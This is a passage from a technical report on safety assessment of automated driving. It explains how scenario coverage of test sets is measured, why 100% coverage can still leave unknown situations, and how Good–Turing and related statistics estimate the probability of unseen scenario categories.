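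| Great Britain, draft principles | Draft under a binding Act | Control during unexpected events | No figure in the published summary | To follow from the authorisation regime |
| United States, NHTSA guidance | Voluntary; under revision | No approval before sale | No federal threshold | Monitoring and reporting among proposed topics |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Search for them and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable | Evidence for the argument | Field observation |
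| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Hazard prompts and an independently checked safety case | Evidence for the argument | Safety performance indicators |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Analysis of AI errors and data gaps | Evidence for the argument | Measures during operation |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary guidance | Safety by design, verification and validation | Evidence for demonstrating safety | Post-deployment activities |
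| EASA guidance | Not binding; rules proposed in 2025 | Data must span the declared ODD | Complete and representative data | Continued monitoring |

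## How to measure what a test set covers

The rules let the manufacturer choose its own metric and target, so an assessor has to know how engineers produce a coverage figure. They list the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), divide each into values, and define scenario categories. They then assign every test to a category, count the categories that contain a test, and examine the empty ones. The counting is mechanical, so most of the judgement goes into drawing up the list before anyone runs a test.

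### Conditions, values and categories

Some conditions fall into natural categories, since a junction either has a traffic light or doesn't. Speed, light and rainfall are continuous, so engineers must decide how to divide them into ranges. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for well-defined coverage. However, *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that it leaves these boundaries to each field's standards or, where there are none, to expert judgement.

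Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, describe the usual criterion for a good boundary between test ranges, the uniformity hypothesis, which holds that the test result does not depend on which value within a range the tester picks. In their example of a car's braking system, one range runs from 30 to 80 km/h, so a test at 35 km/h also counts for 72 km/h. That is a bold assumption, because a car needs roughly four times the braking distance at the higher speed. For learned components, which make some errors unpredictably, they relax the hypothesis to require that every test in a category have the same probability of failure. They propose that engineers keep subdividing categories until they expect this to be true.

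Engineers then group scenarios into categories. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) distinguish a scenario, which has measured positions and speeds, from a scenario category, which is a description in words. The category "cut-in" includes every instance of a vehicle changing lane to get in front of the car. Tags add detail, such as a vehicle on the left that prevents the car from moving aside.

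### Counting combinations

Suppose an ODD has 20 conditions with five values each. That gives 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, complete combinations. A simulator running a million tests every second would need about three years to test them all.

Engineers therefore usually aim to cover every combination of values for a few conditions at a time. In pairwise testing, each value of each condition must appear at least once with each value of every other condition. Twenty conditions with five values each form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 4,750 combinations to cover. Each test sets a value for all 20 conditions, so it covers one combination for each of the 190 pairs. Covering all 4,750 takes at least 4,750 / 190 = 25 tests.

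Twenty-five tests are too few for this ODD. They would have to contain every pair exactly once. Each test would share its value for any given condition with four other tests, and those four would have to be different for each condition, because two tests that shared two values would repeat a pair. Twenty conditions would therefore require 80 other tests, and there are only 24. Twenty-five tests can cover at most six such conditions, though a few dozen are enough for 20. Mathematicians call such test sets covering arrays, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology keeps an online database of them, according to *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017).

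The numbers rise quickly when engineers combine more conditions:

| Conditions combined | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 625 |
| All 20 | About 95 trillion | About 95 trillion |

*A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), a guide to a simulation tool for testing autonomous vehicles, gives an example with four starting speeds for the car, three starting positions and four pedestrian speeds, which make 48 combinations. A pairwise plan covers every pair of values from different parameters in 16 tests, but it tests each combination of car speed and pedestrian speed only once. For example, it tests the car at 10 m/s with the slowest pedestrian from only one of the three positions. If the car fails at those speeds only from another position, the plan will miss the fault despite having 100% pairwise coverage.

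A single score can also hide which combinations are missing. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a measure for simulated driving that adds the coverage of single conditions to the coverage of selected pairs:

Coverage = α × (weighted average over single conditions) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

The score includes pairs of values because driving failures often arise from a combination of context and behaviour. The tester chooses α, the weight between 0 and 1 given to coverage of single values. A test set that covers every single value but only 40% of the pairs scores 70% with α at 0.5 and 94% with α at 0.9, so an assessor should ask for the two coverage figures separately.

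### What combination testing finds and misses

The argument for testing small combinations of conditions is that most faults need only a few conditions to trigger them. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing two to four inputs at a time could find more than 90% of software failures. Those studies looked at software in general, and the figure may not apply to a neural network that processes camera images, because such a network responds to thousands of details at once.

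Combination tests have found serious faults in driving software. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that ran them in simulation on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo hit pedestrians crossing the road in some scenarios and failed to make simple right turns in others.

A covering array can miss faults that need more conditions at once than it was built to combine. For example, a camera might lose a pedestrian only when low sun, a wet road, dark clothing, a bend and a parked van occur together. If each of these five conditions has five possible values, there are 3,125 combinations, and a plan of 50 tests can cover at most 1.6% of them. Engineers therefore usually add random tests to a covering array.

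Measuring coverage is also different from measuring performance. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested an object detector on photographs chosen to cover combinations of two, three and four conditions, and compared the results with those from random samples. The more conditions they combined, the less the chosen photographs resembled the data as a whole, and the test did not reproduce the developer's accuracy figure. In a second experiment, they tested a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, for which the developer's figure was about 95.5%. Choosing evenly from all categories gave a clearly different figure. Choosing common categories more often gave one closer to the developer's, and the gap narrowed further when they also modelled how the attributes depend on one another.

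Both experiments used images from the training data, so neither shows how the networks would perform on a street. But they illustrate the conflict between EASA's demand for complete data and its demand for representative data. A covering array gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, so the pass rate on it does not estimate reliability in service.

### Four questions about driving data

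A covering array specifies tests to build, but many developers instead extract scenarios from recorded driving. The recordings may lack part of the ODD, or the engineers may overlook something that was recorded. De Gelder and colleagues separate these problems into four questions.

| | Relative to the ODD | Relative to the driving data |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Do the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the ODD? | Do they cover all relevant aspects of the data? |
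| **Completeness** | Do the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD? | Do the scenarios describe all relevant details in the data? |

They use "completeness" to mean that nothing is missing from the data or the descriptions. For example, the data are incomplete if the sensors failed to record a vehicle's path. They propose metrics for the two coverage questions but leave measuring completeness to future research.

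They tried the metrics on highD, a set of drone recordings that covers more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as if it were the automated car. Software then searched the recordings for ten scenario categories, such as a cut-in or a vehicle ahead slowing down, and found more than 200,000 scenarios.

To measure coverage of the ODD, they combined the ten categories with 18 tags, which gave 180 cells, and counted the scenarios in each:

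Coverage(n) = [sum over all cells of min(n, scenarios in the cell)] / (n × number of cells)

The number n is how many examples the engineers want in every cell. Examples beyond n do not raise coverage, so extra recordings of ordinary cut-ins cannot make up for an empty cell. Coverage was 100% with n at 10, and the published counts work out to 96.6% with n at 100. The cell with the fewest examples has 12 scenarios, in which the car changes lane with a vehicle behind it in the next lane while a nearby vehicle moves to the right. Engineers can fill a gap like this by recording more of these scenarios or simulating them.

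The 100% is less impressive given the tags used, which describe the type, position, speed and manoeuvres of nearby vehicles. The only vehicle types are car and truck, because highD contains no others, and there are no tags for weather, darkness or roadworks. De Gelder and colleagues recommend deriving tags from the ODD, and their experiment was only an illustration. Still, a developer that derives tags from its own recordings will tend to find that the recordings cover them.

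De Gelder and colleagues measured coverage of the driving data as the share of recorded time that belonged to at least one scenario, which was about 75%. In the other 25%, either no other vehicle was present or none was doing anything in the listed categories. Adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise coverage to 100% without any new recordings. They note that two very broad categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also reach 100% but leave out important details. An assessor who sees coverage rise between two versions of a safety case should therefore check whether the developer added tests or changed the categories.

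They also checked whether each vehicle near the car had a main part in at least one scenario. Every vehicle that came within 10 metres ahead of the car in the same lane did. Coverage fell when they looked further ahead, and substantially so when they included neighbouring lanes or the area behind the car.

Coverage of driving data is more useful than coverage of tags for finding unknown scenarios. A stretch of recording that fits no category shows a real event missing from the list, which an engineer can watch, whereas an empty cell in a table of tags is a situation somebody has already named. This only works for events that the sensors recorded, and only if the categories are narrow enough that some events fit none of them. False detections can also inflate the coverage score by assigning a strange event to a familiar category.

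De Gelder and colleagues describe another gap, between the ODD and the conditions the system actually encounters. They leave how to measure it to future research.

### Trees of scenario features

A flat list of features allows many combinations that cannot occur, such as a lane change on a road with one lane. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) arranges the features in a tree so that each appears only where it makes sense. If a road is either a junction with three optional features or a single-lane stretch with two others, the tree has 2³ + 2² = 12 scenario classes. Treating the road type and the five features as independent yes/no choices would give 64.

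A recording has a feature if it satisfies the logical formula for that feature. A vehicle counts as driving through a junction if it is on a junction for at least 80% of the recorded moments. A pedestrian counts as crossing if at some moment they are in the car's lane and no more than 10 metres ahead. A pedestrian who leaves the lane when the car is still 11 metres away does not count, so a coverage figure depends on such thresholds as well as on the list of features.

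Scenario class coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number that the classification tree allows. In a small example, Schallau and colleagues vary whether the car turns left or goes straight, whether there is oncoming traffic and whether a pedestrian crosses. That makes eight classes, so one recorded drive covers one of the eight, or 12.5%.

They then ran 100 five-minute simulations of urban traffic and analysed each from the viewpoint of every vehicle, which produced 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving. They measured the coverage of the full tree and of several smaller trees made from parts of it:

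| Features in the tree | Scenario class coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing in different environments | Over 90% |
| Moving objects | 72% |
| Roads, lanes, signs and moving objects | 48% |
| Full tree | 26% |

All six figures describe the same drives. A developer could truthfully report 100% or 26%, depending on how much of the tree it used.

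More driving of the same kind would close the gap only slowly. In the tree that combined roads with moving objects, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for 75% of the segments. The full tree left 3,702 classes unobserved, too many to inspect, so Schallau and colleagues looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five. One was a yield sign with heavy traffic, which never occurred because the simulated maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. A different map would fix that, but another thousand hours on the same maps probably would not.

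Some of the missing classes may be impossible. Schallau and colleagues did not consider it feasible to check which combinations in the tree could really occur, so the tree gives only an upper limit on their number. The gaps behind a low score therefore need to be explained before anyone treats the score as a failure.

### Counting activity inside a neural network

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the system. Testers of ordinary software often measure statement coverage, the share of program statements that their tests run, because a fault in a statement that never runs will stay hidden. A neural network's behaviour depends on learned weights, so statement coverage reveals little about it. DeepXplore, a 2017 tool, introduced neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *An Overview of Structural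 Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage.

The measure is easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage, and reports unusual behaviour that appeared only after coverage was complete. Later metrics are stricter, but their link to faults is weak. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment that measured one of them on 200 test sets of 1,000 images, some of which had been altered to fool the network. Sets with a larger share of altered images tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several metrics with the number of faults found and concluded that the metrics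 were "not a good indicator of fault detection".

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) reports a dissenting result. It proposes a metric based on how widely the outputs in each layer vary, and reports that this metric tracks a test set's ability to reveal faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, dispute both the evidence and the metric. They show that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The metric's inventors suggested counting only tests that raise the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.42%. The metric also has no maximum, so it cannot indicate when to stop testing. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025),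 in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and list the link between internal coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. For now, an assessor has little reason to accept internal coverage as evidence of safety, although it may help developers generate tests.

### Why 100% coverage can leave any number of unknowns

Every external measure above is the fraction of items on a list that the tests contain. Relevant conditions that nobody listed are in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so the fraction is the same however many there are. Coverage of 100% is therefore compatible with any amount of ontological uncertainty.

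Finding a missing condition can lower coverage even though the test set hasn't changed. Suppose the engineers have covered all 4,750 pairs in the ODD with 20 conditions, then realise that they left out where pedestrians cross, which also has five values. The new condition adds 20 × 25 = 500 pairs. If pedestrians in the old tests always used crosswalks, those tests cover 100 of the new pairs, and coverage falls from 100% to 4,850 / 5,250, or 92.4%. The size of the drop doesn't show how dangerous the omission was. A developer whose approval depends on a high percentage has a reason not to look for missing conditions, so an assessor should treat a fall of this kind as a good sign.

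*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) makes the same objection to de Gelder's use of tags, that it relies heavily on expert knowledge and cannot detect unknown scenarios outside the predefined tags. The objection applies fully to coverage of the ODD but is less damaging to coverage of driving data, where the unexplained 25% of the recordings could have contained something new.

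However, an unlisted condition is not always dangerous. Madala and Do (2021), in *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish what is unknown to the engineers from what is unknown to the vehicle or to one of its learned models. A model can respond correctly to something its engineers never considered, because it generalises from similar examples. It can also miss a pedestrian it recognised one frame earlier, even though any list of conditions would include pedestrians. Engineers therefore need to test the model to find out what it can handle, because a list of conditions records only what they know.

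### Extending the list

An incomplete list can be extended. In a structured analysis, experts go through road users, surroundings and behaviour one by one, and field data add whatever the experts forgot. According to Madala and Do, omissions arise when analysts overlook an object or one of its attributes, such as a type of clothing, or do not know about something that exists in only a few places. Pooled data should help fill these local gaps. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes SUNRISE, a European project that connects separate scenario databases so that users can search them as if they were one.

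Test results can also point to a missing condition. If the uniformity hypothesis is true, all tests in a category have the same chance of failure. When some fail far more often than others, something the engineers did not list is probably affecting the result. For instance, a team might find that braking tests in the category "wet road, 30 to 80 km/h" fail mainly on one stretch of track, and discover that its surface is different. But the team would find this only if it tested on more than one surface, which would happen only by luck if it had never thought of surfaces.

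These methods all add to a list, but none shows when the list is long enough. Practitioners face the same difficulty. For *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company, in six countries. The interviewees described the kind of work that the reply recommends. One company continually adds road data and generated scenarios to its collection and sorts them by environment and driving conditions. Another interviewee suggested combining AI-generated scenarios with large amounts of real data to find unexpected situations, though a third warned that generated scenarios can be unrealistic.

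None of them reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. They described a mix of requirements set in advance, coverage and performance measures, and mileage targets. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear, and two mentioned that time and resources limit how much they test. Some look for saturation, the point at which the vehicle's behaviour stays consistent with expectations as mileage grows, but one of them said it is hard to know how much road data is enough.

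Nine interviews cannot prove that no company has a better method. The researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts and did not inspect the companies' tests. But six of the companies have more than 10,000 employees, and the interviewers asked specifically about acceptance criteria. If a widely accepted method existed, at least one interviewee would probably have mentioned it.

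The reply is therefore right that unknown scenarios can become known, but that does not make 100% coverage mean more than it did. An assessor can ask for a dated record of every addition to the list, with the test, incident or analysis that prompted it. If new categories are still appearing every month, the list is unfinished, and the assessor can use the rate at which they appear to help estimate the unseen share. A record with no recent additions is harder to interpret, because it can mean that little remains to be found or that nobody is looking.

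## How to estimate what the test set has missed

The rate at which new scenario categories appear in driving data gives some information about those that have not appeared yet. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. For a vehicle, the quantity to estimate is the missing mass, which is the total probability, in operation, of the scenario categories absent from the sample. An assessor can use it to estimate how often the vehicle will meet one of these categories, but not to identify them.

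The methods need a random sample of the driving the vehicle will do, so they apply to recorded driving but not to covering arrays or other tests that engineers designed.

### How much driving it takes to see a rare category

Suppose a category makes up a share p of all scenarios. A randomly chosen scenario falls outside it with probability 1 − p, and n independent scenarios all fall outside it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of seeing the category at least once, a developer needs this probability to be 0.05:

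(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For a category with a probability of one in a million, n is about 3 million. If each scenario lasts ten seconds, this many scenarios take more than 8,300 hours of driving.

The same formula, used in reverse, shows that if a category has not appeared in n samples, its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Painsky (2022) derives it this way in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. Uber's fleet had driven its Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if those passes were independent, an event that had never occurred on any of them could still occur as often as once in every 17,000 passes.

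A developer usually worries about more than one rare category. With 100 of them, each at one in a million, the chance of missing any particular one has to fall to 0.05/100 to keep the chance of missing at least one below 5%. This requires ln(100/0.05) / p, or about 7.6 million samples, which is only about two and a half times as many as a single category requires.

This correction requires the number of categories, which is unknown when the categories themselves are, but Painsky proves a bound that works without it. For 10,000 samples at 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.1% for the probability of the most likely unseen category, compared with 0.03% for a single category named in advance. The bound applies to each missing category separately, so it doesn't limit their combined probability. For example, a thousand missing categories, each with a probability of one in 10,000, would make up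 a tenth of all driving.

### A stopping rule for data collection

The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many football stickers a collector must buy to get every player. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, use it to decide when to stop collecting driving data. Each recorded scenario corresponds to a sticker, and each scenario type to a player.

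Engineers first sort their recordings into types and work out each type's share. They then add an imaginary unseen type, choose a probability for it (p_new), and scale the other shares down so that the total is still 1. A computer draws scenarios at random from this list until every type has come up, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. The required sample size is the number of draws that was enough in, say, 95% of the runs. If the engineers have more recordings than that and have met no new type, they can stop.

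In one example, the engineers have 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. With p_new at 0.0001 and a 99% threshold, the rule requires 46,561 scenarios, so they can stop driving. They would have to continue if p_new were 0.00001, because the rule would then require 512,982. The decision depends almost entirely on p_new, and Hauer and colleagues admit that a suitable value is difficult to choose in advance.

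They conclude from the first calculation that, with 99% probability, no new type with a probability of 0.0001 or more exists. The calculation shows only that if one such type existed, the recordings would very probably have included it. The difference matters if there are many rare types. A type with a probability of 0.0001 has a 0.7% chance of being absent from 50,000 samples, so if the road has 100 such types, there is about a 49% chance that at least one is missing from the recordings.

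In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg and colleagues applied the rule to highD, the drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network three times to sort three-second stretches of traffic into categories, producing catalogues with 64, 128 and 253 categories in use. The table gives the number of samples required at 95% in both studies.

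| Data | Categories | p_new = 0.001 | p_new = 0.0001 | p_new = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hauer and colleagues, invented motorway data | 15 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Same, more types | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| Same study, city data based on real drives | 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| Same study, invented city data | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| highD | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
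| highD | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| highD | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most of these figures are close to 3/p_new, so the simulation often adds little to the formula. The large exceptions come from catalogues with known categories rarer than the imaginary one, because the simulation runs until those categories appear again, even though the engineers have already found them. In the invented city data, 15 of the 30 types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, which is why the first requirement is 46,007 instead of about 3,000.

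The number of highD categories matters for the same reason. Dividing the same traffic more finely creates rarer categories, and with p_new at 0.001 the required number of scenarios rises from 3,853 to 35,773. The training set had 9,841 scenarios, so under this rule it would be large enough with 64 categories but far too small with 128. With p_new at 0.00001, the imaginary category largely determines the requirement, which is about 300,000 scenarios for all three catalogues.

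The figure of 29,986 is about three times the size of the training set. The formula would give that result if the rarest of the 128 categories contained a single scenario. The requirement therefore seems to have depended mostly on categories that appeared only once in the training set.

The highD figures are approximate. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, unlike on a real motorway. They also limited the simulation to 100,000 runs, because the precision they wanted would have required up to trillions of runs.

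### The Good–Turing estimate

A much older method uses the categories seen once to estimate the total probability of everything unseen, so nobody has to guess a value for p_new. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

Take a sample of n scenarios, remove one at random, and check whether its category still appears among the rest. It will be absent only if the removed scenario was the sole example of its category. If f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once, the chance of this is f₁/n. The removed scenario stands in for the next one the vehicle will meet, which gives the estimate:

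Missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Averaged over many samples, the estimate f₁/n equals the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ over all categories, while the missing mass equals the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ. The missing mass has an extra factor of 1 − p because all n scenarios must miss the category, rather than the n − 1 left after removing one. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that this difference makes the estimate wrong by at most 1/n on average.

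Suppose a developer has recorded 10,000 scenarios, and 37 categories appear exactly once. The estimated missing mass is 37/10,000, or 0.37%, so about one future scenario in 270 would belong to a category that the recordings lack.

The count of 37 is partly luck, so an assessor also needs an upper limit. Some published limits are distribution-free, which means they hold however the probability is divided among the categories. Rajaraman and colleagues quote one that McAllester and Schapire proved in 2000. With probability greater than 1 − δ, the error of the estimate is at most

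2/n + √(2 ln(3/δ) / n) × (1 + 2 ln(3n/δ))

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0002 + 0.0286 × 27.6, or about 0.79. Adding the estimate of 0.0037 gives an upper limit of 79%, so the theorem, though correct, is nearly useless at this sample size.

Rajaraman and colleagues give a newer, tighter bound, showing that the average squared error is at most 0.6179/n for any distribution, apart from a remainder that becomes negligible in large samples. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of an error of size t or more is at most the average squared error divided by t². Setting this bound to 0.05 gives t = √(0.6179 / (10,000 × 0.05)), or 0.035, and an upper limit of about 3.9%.

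Even this is pessimistic, because it allows for the worst possible distribution. Nearly the worst case is a world with about 1.17 times as many equally likely categories as there are samples. A sample of 10,000 from such a world would contain more than 4,000 categories seen once, and this developer has 37. The same paper gives a formula for the error under a particular distribution:

Average squared error ≈ (1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)]

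Here f₂ is the number of categories seen exactly twice. Strictly, the formula uses the long-run averages of both counts. If f₂ is 18, using the observed counts instead gives a typical error of 0.085 percentage points.

| Method | Missing mass for n = 10,000 and f₁ = 37 |
|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate | 0.37% |
| Estimate plus two typical errors, with f₂ = 18 | 0.54% |
| Upper limit from the worst-case squared error, 95% | 3.9% |
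| Upper limit from McAllester and Schapire, 95% | 79% |

An assessor could reasonably use 0.54% as a working figure and then check whether the safety case would survive 3.9%.

Researchers have since improved modestly on Good–Turing. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that the expected missing mass is almost exactly an alternating sum whose terms depend on the expected numbers of categories seen once, twice, three times and so on. Good–Turing is the first term. In the example above, the second term would be 18 divided by 49,995,000, the number of pairs in the sample, which is too small to matter. Most of the estimate's error comes from chance variation in the counts.

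Lee and Böhme therefore wrote a program that rearranges the sum in many equivalent ways and searches for the version with the smallest estimated squared error for the sample at hand. On artificial data, the resulting estimators had about 80% of Good–Turing's squared error. They beat it in over 96% of runs when there were at least as many samples as categories. This would reduce the typical error by only about 11%, from 0.085 to 0.076 percentage points in the example. The estimators also showed no average gain on the most unequal distribution when samples were scarce. Driving data, with a few common categories and many rare ones, may well resemble that distribution.

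### How finely the categories are drawn

The choice of categories matters far more than the choice of estimator. If engineers put every recording in one category called "driving", f₁ is zero and so is the estimated missing mass. If they describe the same recordings so precisely that no two match, f₁ equals n and the estimate is 100%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the effect in real data from wearable motion sensors rather than vehicles. They extend missing mass to blind-spot mass, the total probability of states that appear fewer than τ times in the sample, where τ is the number of examples the engineers consider enough. When τ is 1, blind-spot mass equals missing mass.

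One of their datasets contains 1,533 five-second recordings of two people. Sorting the recordings by activity, such as walking, gives 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gives 78. As the average number of recordings per state falls from 110 to 35 to 20, the blind-spot mass rises, even though the data haven't changed.

They also divided a different dataset, of 1,674 recordings, even more finely, and found that about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use, but it seems more likely to arise because both datasets are small samples sorted into a great many bins. For 95% of 1,674 recordings to fall in states with at most four recordings each, there must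 be nearly 400 such states.

Although the paper's title refers to Good–Turing, Pal and colleagues calculated these results from plug-in frequencies, which take each state's share of the sample as its probability. A state with no recordings then has a probability of zero, so with τ at 1 the result would always be zero, however much was missing. The 95% therefore describes states that appear in the sample but have few recordings.

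A missing-mass figure is only meaningful alongside the catalogue of categories used to calculate it. An assessor can ask the developer to set the categories before counting and to report the estimate at several levels of detail. To choose among these levels, the assessor can use the uniformity hypothesis from the previous section, that the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a category.

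### Independent samples, a stable world and a classifier that notices

The formulas assume independent samples, but consecutive scenarios on a drive share the same road, weather and time of day. A car that passes one street carnival might record eight scenarios with people in costume on the road. The category then counts as seen eight times instead of once, so it adds nothing to f₁ and the estimate comes out too low. Overlapping recordings have a similar effect. Each of the 1,533 sensor recordings that Pal and colleagues used overlaps the next by half, so a brief movement will usually appear in two.

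A developer can reduce the problem by counting whole drives instead of scenarios. Removing one drive at random eliminates, on average, a number of categories equal to the number found in only one drive, divided by the total number of drives. If the 10,000 scenarios came from 100 drives, and 60 categories appeared in only one drive each, the developer would expect 0.6 new categories on the next drive. The original estimate of 0.37% implies only 0.37 scenarios from unseen categories per drive of 100 scenarios.

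Counting drives does not help if they all took place in the same kind of area. Hauer and colleagues point out that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. If all the drives were in the flatlands, f₁ could fall to zero while every mountain scenario was still missing.

The second assumption is that the future will resemble the period of the recordings. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, warns in a mailing-list post (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025) that every software update and every change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. He was discussing crash statistics, but the warning applies equally here. For example, a count made before e-scooters reached the roads could not have allowed for them.

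A vehicle's own behaviour affects which scenarios it meets, so a software update can change them. In an example from Hauer and colleagues, one version of a system changes lane into a gap and comes too close to another car. A second version keeps a larger distance and never makes the lane change. Recordings of the first version, or of human drivers, are therefore an imperfect sample of what the second will encounter. After a major update, a developer should repeat the count on new drives.

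The third assumption, that the person or program sorting the recordings will recognise a new category, is the easiest to overlook. The network that sorted the highD recordings assigned each one to the nearest entry in its catalogue, however poor the match. It could never report a new category, so the condition "no new type seen" was always true and any sufficiently long drive would satisfy the stopping rule. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their six-type city data, where people drew up the types in advance and fitted the recordings to them.

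Sorting errors can raise or lower the estimate. If a classifier assigns the examples from 20 of the 37 single-example categories to familiar categories, the estimate falls from 0.37% to 0.17%. If sensor glitches create 20 false single-example categories, it rises to 0.57%. An assessor can check for the first error by deleting a known category, such as roundabouts, from the catalogue and seeing whether the classifier reports roundabouts as new. This test is fairly easy, since a category nobody has imagined may be harder to notice than a roundabout.

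It also helps if the classifier is independent of the driving software. Uber's software labelled Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" in turn. It had seen all three categories many times, so a count based on those labels would not have shown anything new that evening.

### Why missing mass is not risk

Missing mass measures how often unseen categories occur, but an assessor needs to know how often they lead to harm. The two are related as follows, where M is the missing mass:

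P(failure) = (1 − M) × P(failure in a seen category) + M × P(failure in an unseen category)

With M at 0.37%, unseen categories add 0.0037 percentage points to the failure rate if the system fails in 1% of them, and 0.185 points if it fails in half of them. The recordings contain no examples of these categories, so we cannot use them to determine which figure is closer.

The severity of failures matters too. If scenarios last ten seconds, a vehicle goes through 360 an hour, and with a missing mass of 0.37%, about 1.3 of them come from unseen categories. The EU regulation's indicative limit is one death per ten million hours. To meet it, even a vehicle that was perfectly safe in every familiar category could cause no more than one death in about 13 million encounters with unfamiliar ones. Showing that the missing mass is 0.37% therefore leaves nearly the whole safety argument still to make.

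Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its consequences. In their example, a fall has a weight of 1.0 and walking 0.2. This is sensible for states with too few examples, but the weight for a state that nobody has seen would have to be a guess.

Koopman uses a lottery as a comparison in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Records of a million Powerball tickets will almost certainly not include a jackpot, which has odds of one in 292 million. The jackpot adds almost nothing to the missing mass, yet a jackpot of $300 million would add about a dollar to the average value of a ticket. Severe crashes are similar in that they are very rare per mile but very harmful when they happen.

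### Heavy-tailed surprises

Koopman also expects the missing mass on open roads to have a heavy-tailed distribution, spread over a huge number of situations that are each too rare to appear in training data but together carry too much risk to ignore. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, likewise describe a "long-tail challenge" of seemingly endless low-probability cases. In an earlier post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a heavy tail could defeat developers who rely on driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on.

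Two imaginary roads show why. Both have the same common categories, and they differ only in their rare ones. The counts are averages.

| | Road A: 100 rare categories at 0.0001 each | Road B: 100,000 rare categories at 0.000000037 each |
|---|---|---|
| Seen once in 10,000 scenarios | 37 | 37 |
| Seen twice | 18 | 0 |
| Missing mass after 10,000 scenarios | 0.37% | 0.37% |
| Missing mass after 100,000 scenarios | Under 0.0001% | 0.37% |

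After 10,000 scenarios, the Good–Turing estimate is the same for both roads. Ten times as much driving would uncover practically every category on road A, but on road B it would uncover about 333 more and leave the missing mass almost unchanged.

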